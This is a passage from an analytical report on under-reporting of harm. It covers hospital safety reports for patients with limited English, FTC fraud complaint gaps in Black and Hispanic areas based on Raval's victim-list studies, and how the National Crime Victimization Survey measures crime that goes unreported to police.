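Black patients had 11% more trigger events than White patients but slightly fewer staff reports. If the two estimates are treated as independent, a rough interval for Black patients' figure in the last column is 0.79 to 0.95, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

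Staff filed significantly fewer reports about patients with limited English, while the events found by triggers did not differ significantly, but this is weaker evidence of a reporting gap than it first appears. The same rough calculation gives an interval of 0.83 to 1.01 for the last column, where a ratio of 1 would mean no gap. The gap was larger for Spanish speakers. Chinese speakers had fewer events by both methods, so they may have suffered less of this kind of harm. The hospital also counted anyone who preferred another language as having limited English, even if they spoke English well, which probably dilutes any gap.

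Language may explain some of the apparent ethnic gap. When the researchers put race, insurance and language into the same model, the shortfalls in staff reports for Latino and Asian patients shrank and were no longer statistically significant, but the shortfall for patients with limited English remained.

Staff reports and triggers cover different events, so the groups could differ in the kind of harm they suffer rather than in how often staff report it. Schulson and colleagues think this is less likely, because earlier research based on billing data found more birth complications among minority patients and those with limited English, and staff reports should pick up such harms.

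*Disparities in Adverse Event Reporting for Hospitalized Children* (Halvorson, Thurtle and colleagues, 2022) compared staff reports with chart reviews at one children's hospital. The researchers reviewed the charts of 834 hospital stays with a trigger tool designed for children and found 270 harms, while staff reports showed 18. Children whose families used an interpreter had fewer staff reports than other children but no fewer harms in the chart review. The researchers found no such gap by race or weight. However, families used an interpreter in only about a tenth of stays, so those children would have had only about two of the 18 reports if reports had been spread evenly. One or two more reports could have removed the difference.

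*Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* seems to be evidence against this. At one US hospital, the racial mix in 2,405 staff reports about obstetric and gynecology patients largely matched the mix of patients. The main exception was Asian patients, who accounted for 4.3% of reports against an expected 5.5%. But the study compared reports with the number of patients, not the number of harms, so it would miss under-reporting about any group that suffers more harm.

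### More harm without more reports

The strongest evidence that language affects harm comes from close monitoring. Khan and colleagues (2020, summarized in Medical Xpress, 2022) monitored 1,666 children at seven North American hospitals between December 2014 and January 2017. Every weekday, clinicians read the medical records and incident reports and asked doctors about problems overnight. They also interviewed families. Pairs of physicians who did not know the parents' preferred language then decided which events were harm.

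Of the 147 children whose parents preferred to speak to staff in a language other than English, 26 (17.7%) suffered harm, compared with 146 (9.6%) of the other 1,519. After adjustment for illness, length of stay and other factors, the first group's odds of harm were about twice as high (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.7).

The triggers in the other two studies showed no such difference. Interviews with families can uncover harms that are not recorded in a chart, such as those caused by a misunderstood instruction, and this may explain part of the disagreement. *Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events*, a study of children whose condition suddenly worsened in hospital, found that those who used another language were 10% more likely to move to intensive care but no more likely to suffer a serious adverse event.

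If a hospital treated 1,000 children in each of Khan's two groups and harmed them at the rates above, it would harm 96 children in the English-speaking group and 177 in the other. If staff filed six reports about each group, the reports would cover about 6% and 3% of the harmed children. A manager who saw only the reports would think the groups equally safe and have no reason to spend more on interpreters.

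### Why staff reports miss these patients

Some complaints fail because staff cannot understand them. Hospitals that take federal insurance payments must provide meaningful access for patients with limited English. Yet the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) cites a study of 2013 data in which about 35% of US hospitals offered no language services. Even in the areas with the greatest need, about one hospital in four had none.

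Staff may also fail to notice that a patient needs an interpreter. In Khan's study, 24 of the 147 parents who preferred a language other than English had gone through the consent process in English because staff had not identified them. *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients*, a review of research from several countries, includes a Dutch study in which 30% of patients who reported poor Dutch had no language barrier noted in their records. Any comparison that relies on such records puts some of these patients in the wrong group.

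As with side effects of medicines, patients often do not know that they can report a harm. They tell their clinicians instead, according to *The Impact of Assessing Patients' Sense of Security*, a 2026 study of nurses. Telling a clinician is harder for people with limited English. In a later survey by Khan's team, they were a quarter as likely as English speakers to say they would freely speak up about a threat to their child's care, according to Medical Xpress. One Spanish-speaking mother in *Communication in the neonatal ICU for Spanish speaking parents* said of words she did not understand, "I keep it to myself as I do not know how to ask."

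When staff know what happened, whether they report it depends on what they think counts as an event. Beecham and colleagues analyzed 400 incident reports from the maternity unit and interviewed 14 clinicians. Clinicians often left out near misses and even serious bleeding after birth if the mother recovered. They were unsure how to classify problems caused by a language barrier, and the reports contained little about such problems. One anaesthetist thought a shortage of telephone interpreters might lead staff to under-report incidents affecting patients who did not speak English. These are the impressions of volunteers at one hospital, but they describe how a staff member's judgment can decide whether harm to a patient is recorded.

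### Closer watching as a rival explanation

Staff may report more errors for the patients they watch more closely. A nurse who can talk easily with a patient may spend longer at the bedside and notice more small errors. English speakers would then have more reports filed about their care, even if staff reported every error they saw. If so, training staff to fill in forms equally for all patients would not help much, but more time with interpreters might.

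Closer monitoring can also raise the trigger rate, because a patient who has more blood tests has more chances to set off a trigger. The higher rate among Black patients could therefore partly reflect more testing. Researchers could check this by counting only triggers from tests that every patient receives on a fixed schedule.

Researchers could separate how closely staff watch patients from how they judge what to report by starting with harms found in an independent review. For each harm, they could check whether staff mentioned it in the patient's notes, which would mean that they had noticed it, and whether they also filed a report. Suppose staff noted 60% of harms to English speakers and 40% of harms to other patients, but reported a fifth of the noted harms in both groups. The reporting rates would be 12% and 8%, and closer watching would explain the whole difference. If staff noted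 the same share of harms in both groups but reported fewer for one, their judgment would be the cause. Notes are an imperfect test, since staff may notice an error and write nothing.

The inspector general's investigators already trace individual harms into hospital systems, so they could run this test by also recording each patient's language. Such data are scarce. MedStar Health, a US hospital group, notes that federal and state agencies have not required hospitals to record race or ethnicity in safety reports, so researchers can study only a handful of health systems.

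A factorial survey, the method used in the 2026 study of nurses, could isolate judgment better. Participants in such a survey read invented cases whose details vary at random. If the cases differed only in the patient's language, any difference in nurses' intention to report would come from judgment, because every nurse would have the same facts. But nurses may act differently on a busy ward than they say they would in a survey.

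### Attempts to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to let families report for themselves. Khan, Baird and Mauskar (2024), in *A Coproduced Family Reporting Intervention to Improve Safety Surveillance and Reduce Disparities*, tested a mobile reporting tool in English and Spanish on a ward for children with complex conditions, where staff explained to families how to use it. Before the tool was introduced, 29.5% of 232 families raised a safety concern in a survey. Afterwards, 38.2% of 208 families raised one through the survey or the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

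The increase was clearer among parents with less than a college education, whose odds of reporting rose 2.6-fold (interval 1.3 to 5.4). That suggests the tool helped people who had been less likely to report, although families in the second period also had two ways to raise a concern instead of one. The study does not break this result down by language, so it does not show whether the Spanish version helped Spanish-speaking families.

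The tool did show how much staff reports leave out. Families used it to raise 42 medical errors, 11 hazards and 47 other concerns, and staff had reported only 15% of these. Gandhi, Schulson and Thomas (2024) point out in *Bringing the equity lens to patient safety event reporting* that family reports are also biased. Confident parents are likely to file more of them.

Another approach is to reduce the harm itself. In *Language-Related Safety Disparities Following a Health Literacy-Informed Rounds Intervention*, Yin, Khan and colleagues (2026) returned to the children in the 2020 study, whose hospitals had introduced a structured way for doctors and nurses to discuss care with families on daily rounds. The share of children who suffered preventable harm fell from 18.8% to 6.4% among those whose parents preferred another language, and from 7.6% to 5.3% among the others. The percentages imply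 that only 13 children in the first group were harmed before the change and 5 after it, and the study had no comparison hospitals, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers measured harm, not staff reporting, so the study does not show whether staff got better at recording the harm that remained.

*Cancer care disparities among patients with limited English proficiency* recommends training interpreters to file safety reports themselves. Interpreters hear the complaint in the patient's own words, so this would remove one step where it can get lost. The reports would still miss patients who never get an interpreter.

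## Consumer fraud complaints in the United States

People who lose money to fraud usually have to report it themselves because, unlike hospital patients, they have no nurse or doctor present to see the harm. Many US complaints go into the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, runs for law enforcement. The FTC takes complaints from the public and adds others from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI's internet crime center, state attorneys general and the money transfer companies Western Union and MoneyGram, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Two other large contributors are the Better Business Bureaus (BBBs), private nonprofits that handle complaints about companies, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that covers loans, credit cards and other financial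 services.

In 2025 Consumer Sentinel received 3 million fraud reports describing $15.9 billion in losses, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion in 2024. The FTC attributes the growth in losses largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. The 70 data sources that the FTC added during 2025 (*Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2026) may also explain part of the growth.

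Most complaints include a zip code and some include an age, but the database holds no information on race or ethnicity. Researchers who want to know which groups complain have to compare neighborhoods.

### Whom victims tell

Few fraud victims complain to a public authority. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) uses victimization surveys that the Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone other than family and friends. Thirty percent of victims complained to the seller or manufacturer, and about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment service. Only 4.8% complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government agency, and fewer than 1% to a state or federal agency.

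Complaint rates varied widely by type of fraud. About 20% of people cheated by a debt relief company complained to a BBB or an agency, compared with less than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. Someone who takes a useless pill and doesn't lose weight may blame themselves or never find out that the pill was useless.

Victims with more education were more likely to complain. Latino victims were less likely to, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. A survey would have trouble detecting such differences in complaints to authorities, because only about one victim in 20 complains to them. Surveys also miss people who never noticed the harm.

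### Company customer lists

A fraudulent company's records can fill that gap. When the FTC sues a company, it sometimes obtains the customer database, which lists everyone who paid. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), FTC economist Raval compared nine such lists with the Consumer Sentinel complaints about the same companies.

| Case | What the company sold or did | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
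|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (name withheld) | Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | 0.35 | $40 to $90 |
| Ideal | Charged payday loan applicants | 2,010,169 | 0.70 | $30 to $40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Fake computer security scans | 304,493 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Platinum | Targeted payday loan applicants | 69,576 | 7.3 | $110 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunities | 11,361 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
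| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | 28.8 | $1,600 to $8,000 |
| PHLG | Moved money for imposter scams | 2,641 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunities | 1,801 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

Victims of the MoneyNow scheme were about 400 times as likely to complain as victims in Case B. If investigators ranked the nine companies by number of complaints, Case B would still come first because it had so many victims, but MoneyNow would come eighth, behind companies that took far less from each person.

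Mostly Black zip codes had 2.85 times as many Platinum victims per resident as the national average, but only 1.42 times as many complaints. Their reporting rate was therefore about half the average (1.42 / 2.85). Comparing groups by complaints alone, without the victim lists, would understate how much harder the company hit Black neighborhoods.

Neighborhoods also differ in income, education and age, so Raval built a model of victims and complaints in 28,604 zip codes that included these and other characteristics. Each characteristic has one coefficient for the victim rate (β_V) and another for the complaint rate (β_C). If a characteristic changes from X to Y, the number of complaints per victim changes by a factor of

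e^((β_C − β_V)(Y − X))

If the two coefficients are equal, the factor is 1 and the characteristic has no effect on the reporting rate. The factor is 0.39 for an all-Black zip code compared with one with no Black residents, or 61% fewer complaints per victim. The same comparison for Hispanic residents gives 0.57, or 43% fewer. The version published in *Marketing Science* in 2020 has the same two figures. Few zip codes are at either extreme, and the formula implies smaller gaps for mixed ones. A half-Black zip code would have about 38% fewer complaints per victim than one with no Black residents, and a half-Hispanic zip code about 25% fewer than one with no Hispanic residents.

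The Black share had a negative effect in all nine cases, and it was statistically significant in six. The Hispanic share had a negative effect in seven cases and a significant one in five. Doubling an area's median income raised complaints per victim by 31%. A higher share of college graduates made little difference, which is surprising because educated victims in Anderson's surveys complained more.

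Like the county study of drug side effects, this one describes areas rather than people. The nine cases also exclude the frauds that people report least, because Raval needed at least 150 complaints about each company and the FTC often finds its cases through complaints. If a fraud mainly affects people who never complain, the FTC may never sue the company or obtain its customer list.

### Knowing where to complain

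Raval tested several explanations for the gap by repeating the analysis on subsets of the cases and complaints. The table shows how much complaints per victim fall as the Black or Hispanic share of an area rises from 0% to 100%.

| Cases and complaints | Black share | Hispanic share |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cases | 61% | 43% |
| Five cases with small losses ($30 to $110) | 52% | 76% |
| Three cases with large losses (about $2,000 or more) | 80% | 47% |
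| Complaints to government, seven cases | 82% | 58% |
| Complaints to BBBs, seven cases | 51% | 71% |
| Complaints to government, Ideal case only | 70% | 58% |
| Complaints to BBBs, Ideal case only | 63% | 74% |

Raval concluded that lack of information was not the main cause of the lower complaint rates in heavily Black and Hispanic areas. If victims there were less likely to notice the fraud or to know where to report it, the gap should shrink when the loss is large. A victim may overlook a $30 charge on a bank statement, but someone who pays $2,800 for a business that does not exist will notice and has good reason to find out where to complain. The gap did not disappear in the large-loss cases, and for Black areas it was wider.

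For Hispanic areas, though, the gap narrowed from 76% to 47%, which is consistent with information being part of the problem. The evidence on large losses is also thin. It comes from three companies that sold business opportunities or coaching and drew 774 complaints in total, and people who pay thousands of dollars to start a business may not be typical of their neighborhoods.

In October 2020 the FTC replaced the seven-step complaint form on its website with a two-step one. It also stopped telling people at the outset that it could not resolve individual complaints, and instead told them that reporting would help protect their community. Grosz and Raval (2024), in *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, compared the days just before and after the change. Online complaints rose by 28%, while complaints by telephone and to the BBBs and CFPB did not change significantly. The number of visitors to the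 site did not rise, so the increase came from a larger share of visitors finishing the form.

The easier form did not close the racial gap. Grosz and Raval estimated each person's likely race from their name and found that complaints rose by 31% for White consumers, 27% for Black consumers, 24% for Latino consumers and 34% for Asian consumers. When they also used location, the increases for Black and Latino consumers fell to 20% and 22%. They also found that more complaints came from areas where victims had been least likely to complain, which seems to conflict with these results. But that measure relies on zip codes, and the share of people who gave one rose by 9 percentage points with the new form, so some of the shift may come from a change in who gave a zip code.

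### Distrust of government and of other people

If victims avoided complaining because they distrusted the government, the gap should be smaller for complaints to the BBBs, which are private. It was larger in Hispanic areas but smaller in Black areas, at 51% against 82% for government complaints, which does fit distrust of government. Raval gives this difference little weight because the split between government and BBB complaints varied between cases, with government agencies receiving 4% of the complaints in Case B and 85% in MoneyNow. In the Ideal case, where the split was nearly even, the gap in Black areas was 70% for government and 63% for the BBBs, a difference that could be due to chance.

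Opinion surveys also give little support to the idea. In the long-running US General Social Survey, 24% of White respondents agreed that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country, compared with 26% of Black and 31% of Hispanic respondents. The groups differed much more on whether most people can be trusted: 39% of White respondents thought so, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents.

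Raval argued from this that a broader distrust, or a feeling of exclusion from society, explains the gap better. A complaint to the FTC mostly helps other people, since the agency does not resolve individual cases, and people who feel that society offers them little may see no reason to file one. But Raval reached this explanation largely by elimination, and nobody asked the victims how much they trusted anyone. Raval also expected the gap to be widest in poor areas, where earlier research found the most alienation, but it was not. In Black areas, complaints per victim were 61% lower where the median household income was $30,000 and 66% lower where it was $100,000.

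Every row of the table after the first leaves out PHLG, the company that moved money for imposter scams. About 90% of the complaints in that case went to Western Union or MoneyGram, which had sent the payments. The case also had the smallest gap for Black areas, an 18% fall that could be due to chance, and heavily Hispanic areas seem to have complained slightly more than others. Victims may find it easier to complain to a business they have already dealt with, which can then pass the complaint on as a proxy reporter. The case had only 289 complaints, so it is weak evidence that the choice of channel matters.

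### Language and immigration

Raval found that where 10% of residents were foreign-born, complaints per victim fell by 57% as the Hispanic share of the population went from 0% to 100%, but where 50% were foreign-born, they rose by 52%. Similarly, complaints fell by 45% where 10% of residents spoke a language other than English and rose by 20% where 50% did. If language barriers or fear of immigration enforcement explained why heavily Hispanic areas complain less, the gap should instead be wider in places with more immigrants. Raval suggested that the children and grandchildren of immigrants may feel more alienated than the immigrants themselves.

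These results are evidence against language alone producing the gap, but only weak evidence that language does not matter. The share of Hispanic residents and the share who speak another language are highly correlated (0.88), so the model has trouble separating their effects. The 45% figure describes an entirely Hispanic zip code where only 10% of residents speak another language, and hardly any such zip codes can exist.

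Customer lists are also poorly suited to detecting a language barrier, because a company that advertises only in English will have few customers who cannot read English. The FTC already took complaints in Spanish by telephone and online, so even a perfect test on Hispanic areas would reveal little about people who speak Vietnamese or Arabic.

### Weighting the complaints

Raval used the model to correct complaint counts. The victim rate in an area is its complaint rate multiplied by the number of victims per complaint, and the model predicts the second figure from the area's characteristics. Each zip code's weight is

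e^(Σ(β_V − β_C) × D)

where D stands for each characteristic in turn. Raval then divided all the weights by the weight of the median zip code, so that a typical place has a weight of 1. Half of all zip codes have weights between 0.86 and 1.19. The median for majority-Black zip codes is 1.97, so a complaint from one of them counts about twice. In Los Angeles, complaints from South Central and East LA count more than double, and those from Malibu and Santa Monica count less than one.

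In 2015, areas that were almost entirely Black filed 30% to 40% more fraud complaints per person than areas with no Black residents, but after weighting, their implied rate of victimization was about 3.5 times as high. Almost entirely Hispanic areas filed about half as many complaints per person as areas with no Hispanic residents, but their implied rate of victimization was about 10% higher. In areas that were 25% to 50% Hispanic, the implied rate was close to 50% higher than in areas with no Hispanic residents.

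Part of the Black-White difference reflects income and other characteristics. With these held constant, fraud complaints from 2014 to 2018 were 7% higher in entirely Black areas than in areas with no Black residents. After Raval weighted the complaints, the estimated difference in victimization was 161%. Raval later counted victims directly in 23 cases, without using complaints, and found a difference of 116%. Both estimates imply that entirely Black areas suffer at least twice as much fraud, though the FTC's choice of cases affects both.

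Weighting assumes that the reporting rates in nine cases apply to every kind of fraud. It also cannot reveal a fraud that nobody in a community reports, because zero complaints multiplied by two is still zero. Investigators need to hear from at least a few victims to discover a new scam.

### Different agencies, different pictures

The groups that appear to suffer most from fraud, judging by raw complaint rates, differ depending on which agency received the complaints. Raval (2019), in *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, analyzed 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018. The table compares complaints per resident in areas at 100% and 0% for each characteristic, holding the others constant.

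| Characteristic of the area | FTC | BBBs | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 14% higher | 63% higher | 273% higher |
| Hispanic residents | 27% lower | 45% lower | 29% higher |
| College graduates | 68% higher | 45% higher | 254% higher |

An analyst using only FTC data would conclude that Hispanic areas have fewer problems than other areas, while one using only CFPB data would conclude that they have more. Of the three datasets, only the CFPB's is fully public.

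The CFPB deals almost entirely with finance, and people in Black areas complain far more about finance than about fraud. Complaints about credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports, were more than six times as common in entirely Black areas as in areas with no Black residents. Subject matter does not fully explain the difference between the agencies, however. When Raval looked only at financial complaints, entirely Black areas complained 276% more to the CFPB, compared with 100% more to the FTC. The CFPB was a new agency that had attracted much attention, which may have changed who knew about it.

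Without victim lists, nobody can tell how much of the high rate of financial complaints from Black areas is due to greater harm. The weights from the nine fraud cases may not suit financial complaints.

A change to the CFPB's complaint form will make the figures harder to interpret. According to the National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the change, on February 4, 2026, the CFPB began warning people not to complain about credit reporting unless they had already filed a dispute with the credit bureau, and requiring them to agree to statements about their eligibility. If complaints about credit bureaus now fall, the drop will probably be steepest in Black areas, where they were most common, and could look like an improvement.

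### How much money goes unreported

The FTC uses the same nine cases to estimate total losses to fraud. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) puts the overall cost of fraud in 2024 at between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion. For people aged 60 and over, who reported losing $2.4 billion, the estimate was between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

The higher estimate assumes that people who lost less than $1,000 reported 2.0% of their losses, and people who lost more reported 6.7%. Dividing the reported losses by those rates gives:

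- under $1,000: $154 million ÷ 0.02 = $7.7 billion
- $1,000 or more: $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 = $188 billion

The lower estimate differs only in assuming that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. These people were 13% of those who reported a loss but accounted for 93% of the money. The estimate therefore leaves their $11.8 billion unchanged and raises only the smaller losses. The FTC calls this approach very conservative, and the estimate is certainly too low, since some people who lose their savings tell no one. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so there is no measured reporting rate for the losses that make up most of the reported total.

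Both percentages depend heavily on a few cases. They match the simple averages of the case rates in Raval's data, which count each case equally regardless of size. The 2.0% comes from six cases. Fewer than 1% of victims complained in five of them, but 10.9% did in the sixth, PHLG. Without PHLG, the average would be about 0.26%, and the estimate for small losses would rise from $7.7 billion to about $60 billion. The 6.7% is the average of 2.8%, 2.9% and 14.4%. Pooling the victims of those three cases instead gives 3.9%, which would put large losses above $320 billion. The true total could therefore exceed $195.9 billion, but it could also be much lower if people who lose very large sums report more often than 6.7% of the time.

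The FTC applies the same reporting rates to every group, varying them only by the size of the loss. Its estimate for older adults uses their share of reported losses in each size range: 22% below $1,000, 28% from $1,000 to $10,000, and 43% above that. About 27% of the losses were reported without an age, and staff assumed that those people had the same ages as others who lost similar amounts. The FTC made no adjustment for race, ethnicity or language, even though it took the reporting rates from Raval's study. Within each size range, the method raises the total but leaves each group's share the same as in the reports, like the multiplier in the phone company example.

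In 2024, someone else filed about 16% of the FTC reports about people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 4% for people in their twenties to sixties. For the 80-and-over group, the median loss was $6,000 in reports filed by others, against $1,650 in all reports. Relatives may report mostly large losses, or may only find out about the fraud when the loss is large. Older people with no relative to report for them are likely to go uncounted.

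### Complaining in other languages

Federal agencies' duty to serve people with limited English has rested mostly on presidential orders. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers organizations that receive federal money, such as hospitals, but not the agencies' own operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025). In 2000, Executive Order 13166 required the agencies themselves to give people with limited English "meaningful access" to their services. In March 2025, Executive Order 14224 rescinded that order and made English the official language of the United States. The new order lets agencies keep offering services in other languages, but Justice Department guidance in July 2025 encouraged them to cut multilingual services that are not essential.

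The FTC's language access plan notes that the 2000 order did not bind the FTC because it is an independent agency, so its language services were voluntary even before the change. They are easy to withdraw because no statute requires a fraud complaint line in Korean.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which has members from both parties, unanimously approved its 2026 report on language access. The commission counted 27.6 million people with limited English proficiency, about 8.7% of the population over age five. The report focuses on hospitals and food assistance rather than fraud, but some of its findings apply to complaint lines. Community organizations told the commission that agencies mostly serve Spanish speakers well, while speakers of less common languages struggle to get an interpreter. The commission also found that agencies lack data on which languages people need.

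The FTC expanded its language services in 2023. People can report fraud online in English or Spanish, or by telephone through interpreters for many other languages, including Mandarin, Tagalog, Vietnamese and Arabic, according to the FTC's announcement. American Community Media reports that almost 200 languages are available in *FTC Scales Language Barriers to Battle Scammers*. The interpreter lines are open from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FTC's information for businesses, so they close at 2 p.m. on the West Coast, before many people finish work.

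According to its instructions, the CFPB offers an online form only in English and help by telephone in more than 180 languages. Staff translate the complaint into English and send it to the company. The company usually replies in English, and the person has to call again to hear a translation.

Each agency accepts many more languages by telephone than online. The FTC's Tagalog handout advises readers who prefer to report online to ask someone they trust to do it in English. A son or daughter can then report on the victim's behalf, but this does not help victims who are too embarrassed to tell their families.

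## Crime surveys that count what the police do not hear about

Raval could count the victims of nine frauds because the FTC had obtained the companies' customer lists. Nobody keeps such a list for assaults or burglaries, so governments estimate the number of victims by asking a random sample of the population whether they have been victims. The United States has run a national survey like this since 1972, now called the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS). The Census Bureau conducts the interviews for the Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS), the statistical agency of the Justice Department.

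### How the survey measures unreported crime

In a typical year, interviewers speak to about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in about 150,000 households. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) describes how the Census Bureau first selects metropolitan areas and counties, and then addresses within them. A household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and interviewers question its members every six months, usually in person the first time and later in person or by telephone.

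Each interview covers the previous six months. The interviewer first jogs the person's memory with short prompts about, for example, attacks with a weapon, attacks at work or school, and attacks by someone they know. The interviewer then fills in a detailed report on each incident, covering what the offender did, any injury, and whether the police found out. BJS works out the type of crime from these answers, so victims do not need to know the legal difference between simple and aggravated assault.

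The survey counts victimizations, so two people robbed together count as two, while a burglary counts as one for the whole household. When someone has suffered the same crime too often to describe each occasion separately, BJS uses their own estimate of the number, up to a maximum of 10. The limit keeps a few extreme answers from distorting the totals, but it also leaves out some harm. If someone's partner hits them every week, they suffer about 26 assaults between interviews, and the survey counts only 10.

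In 2024 the survey found 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, and the police knew about 11.2 of them, a reporting rate of 48%. Both numbers come from the same interviews, so nobody has to match respondents to police files. The 48% includes crimes reported by someone other than the victim, such as a witness or a school official.

Police records provide a rough check on these answers. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2026) reports that the survey's rate of serious violent crime known to the police (rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) varied between 2.8 and 5.3 per 1,000 people over that period, while the rate in police records stayed between 3.7 and 4.0. *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, by the statistician Lohr, notes that the two measures were close for most years between 2000 and 2019 but have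 diverged somewhat since 2020. The two measures define some crimes differently and cover slightly different populations, so they would not match exactly even if everyone surveyed had a perfect memory.

### Which crimes the police hear about

The table shows the percentage of victimizations that the police knew about. The 95% intervals come from the standard errors that Tapp and Coen publish.

| Crime | 2023 (95% interval) | 2024 (95% interval) |
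|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 45% (41 to 49) | 48% (43 to 53) |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% (30 to 62) | 24% (10 to 37) |
| Robbery | 42% (30 to 55) | 73% (63 to 84) |
| Aggravated assault | 57% (48 to 66) | 69% (58 to 80) |
| Simple assault | 41% (36 to 46) | 40% (33 to 48) |
| All property crime | 30% (28 to 31) | 30% (28 to 33) |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% (67 to 78) | 75% (68 to 82) |
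| Other theft | 25% (23 to 26) | 25% (23 to 28) |

Victims report crimes most often when they have something to gain. Insurers usually want a police report before they pay for a stolen car, which probably explains why the police hear about three-quarters of car thefts but only a quarter of other thefts.

Tapp and Coen list several reasons why victims do not go to the police. Some fear reprisals or do not want to get the offender into trouble. Others believe that the police could not or would not help, or see the crime as a personal matter or too trivial to report. Tapp and Coen give no percentages, so the list does not show which reasons matter most.

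In 2024 the police heard about 22% of violent victimizations of people aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% for people aged 65 and over. The younger group suffered 29.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people, about four times the older group's rate of 7.5. For crimes the police knew about, the rates were 6.4 and 4.3, so police records alone would show the younger group's rate as only 1.5 times the older group's.

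The survey shows no comparable gap by race. The police heard about 51% of violent victimizations of Black people and 48% for both White and Hispanic people. The confidence intervals for Black and Hispanic victims extend about 14 points either way, so moderate gaps could exist. The pattern still looks different from fraud, where victims in heavily Black and Hispanic areas were much less likely to complain. This may be because calling the police during an attack can bring immediate help, while a complaint to the FTC mostly helps other people. A group's reporting rate in one system is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

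### What small samples do to the rape figure

The survey included too few rape victims to measure precisely how their likelihood of going to the police changed between 2023 and 2024, though the table implies that it halved. It found that only about 0.14% of people aged 12 or over were victims of rape or sexual assault in 2024. BJS interviewed 109,341 people for that year's figures, so the 24% depends on the answers of no more than about 150 victims.

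The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, gives a better idea of the precision. For a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a percentage p is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The 24% figure has a standard error of 7.07 percentage points, which makes it about as precise as a simple poll of 36 victims. The 2023 figure is no more precise, even though the sample was twice as large. A few people may also account for much of the total. In 2023 an estimated 284,080 people suffered 481,020 rapes or sexual assaults, and one person's answers about a series of attacks can count up to 10 times.

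The fall from 46% to 24% is barely statistically significant. If the two years are treated as independent samples, the true fall could be from 1 to 44 percentage points. Reporting of robbery rose by 31 points in the same year, whereas a sudden loss of trust in the police would presumably have lowered reporting of both crimes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NCVS Redesign 2025 Supporting Statement A* (2024) says that rare crimes such as sexual assault often require several years of data. Averaging 2023 and 2024 gives a reporting rate of about 35%, with an interval of 24% to 45%, which is probably a better guide than either year alone.

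### Two questionnaires in the same year

The 2024 sample was small because BJS was testing a new questionnaire. The old one dated from 1992, and Lohr points out that it still asked about stolen car stereos, VCRs and compact discs. BJS randomly gave half the sample the old questionnaire and the other half the new one. All the 2024 figures above come from the old questionnaire.

Because the split was random, both halves represent the same population in the same year. Any difference larger than chance must come from the questions or from how BJS handled the answers. BJS also changed some of its data processing, according to Newsroom America's *Justice Department Releases First Victimization Estimates From Redesigned National Crime Victimization Survey* (2026). The table compares the old and new counts from Truman and Tapp's *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (2026). The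 last column repeats the share of crimes known to the police, measured with the old questionnaire.

| Crime, 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference | Known to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All violent crime | 6,671,640 | 8,206,700 | +23% | 48% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 560,890 | 910,530 | +62% | 24% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 5,372,740 | +30% | 40% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 1,297,010 | −3% | 69% |
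| Robbery | 642,150 | 626,420 | −2% | 73% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,609,650 | 1,868,170 | +16% | 41% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,120 | 1,190,520 | +42% | 75% |
| Other theft | 10,618,790 | 13,930,220 | +31% | 25% |

The new questionnaire found about 1.5 million more violent victimizations. The increases for rape and simple assault are larger than chance would normally produce, but their size is uncertain. The increase for rape could be anywhere from 16,000 to 680,000 victimizations.

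The crime analyst Asher (2026) observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the two questionnaires generally differed most on crimes that often go unreported. The table mostly fits this pattern. People tend to remember a robbery at gunpoint without much prompting, and they also tend to call the police about it. A shove from a relative is easier to forget or dismiss, both when answering a survey and when deciding whether to call the police. Motor vehicle theft is a clear exception. The police hear about most car thefts, yet the new questionnaire found 42% more of them. Forgetting by victims is unlikely to explain that increase.

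### Why the wording changes the count

The old questionnaire listed rape fifth among seven kinds of attack or threat, after weapons, thrown objects and punches. In a separate prompt, the interviewer asked about forced or coerced sexual activity with a stranger, an acquaintance or someone the person knew well. The interviewer then asked anyone who said yes whether the offender had hit them, knocked them down or attacked them, or had tried or threatened to. BJS counted a rape or sexual assault only if the person said yes to one of these further questions and then described the attack, threat or injury as sexual.

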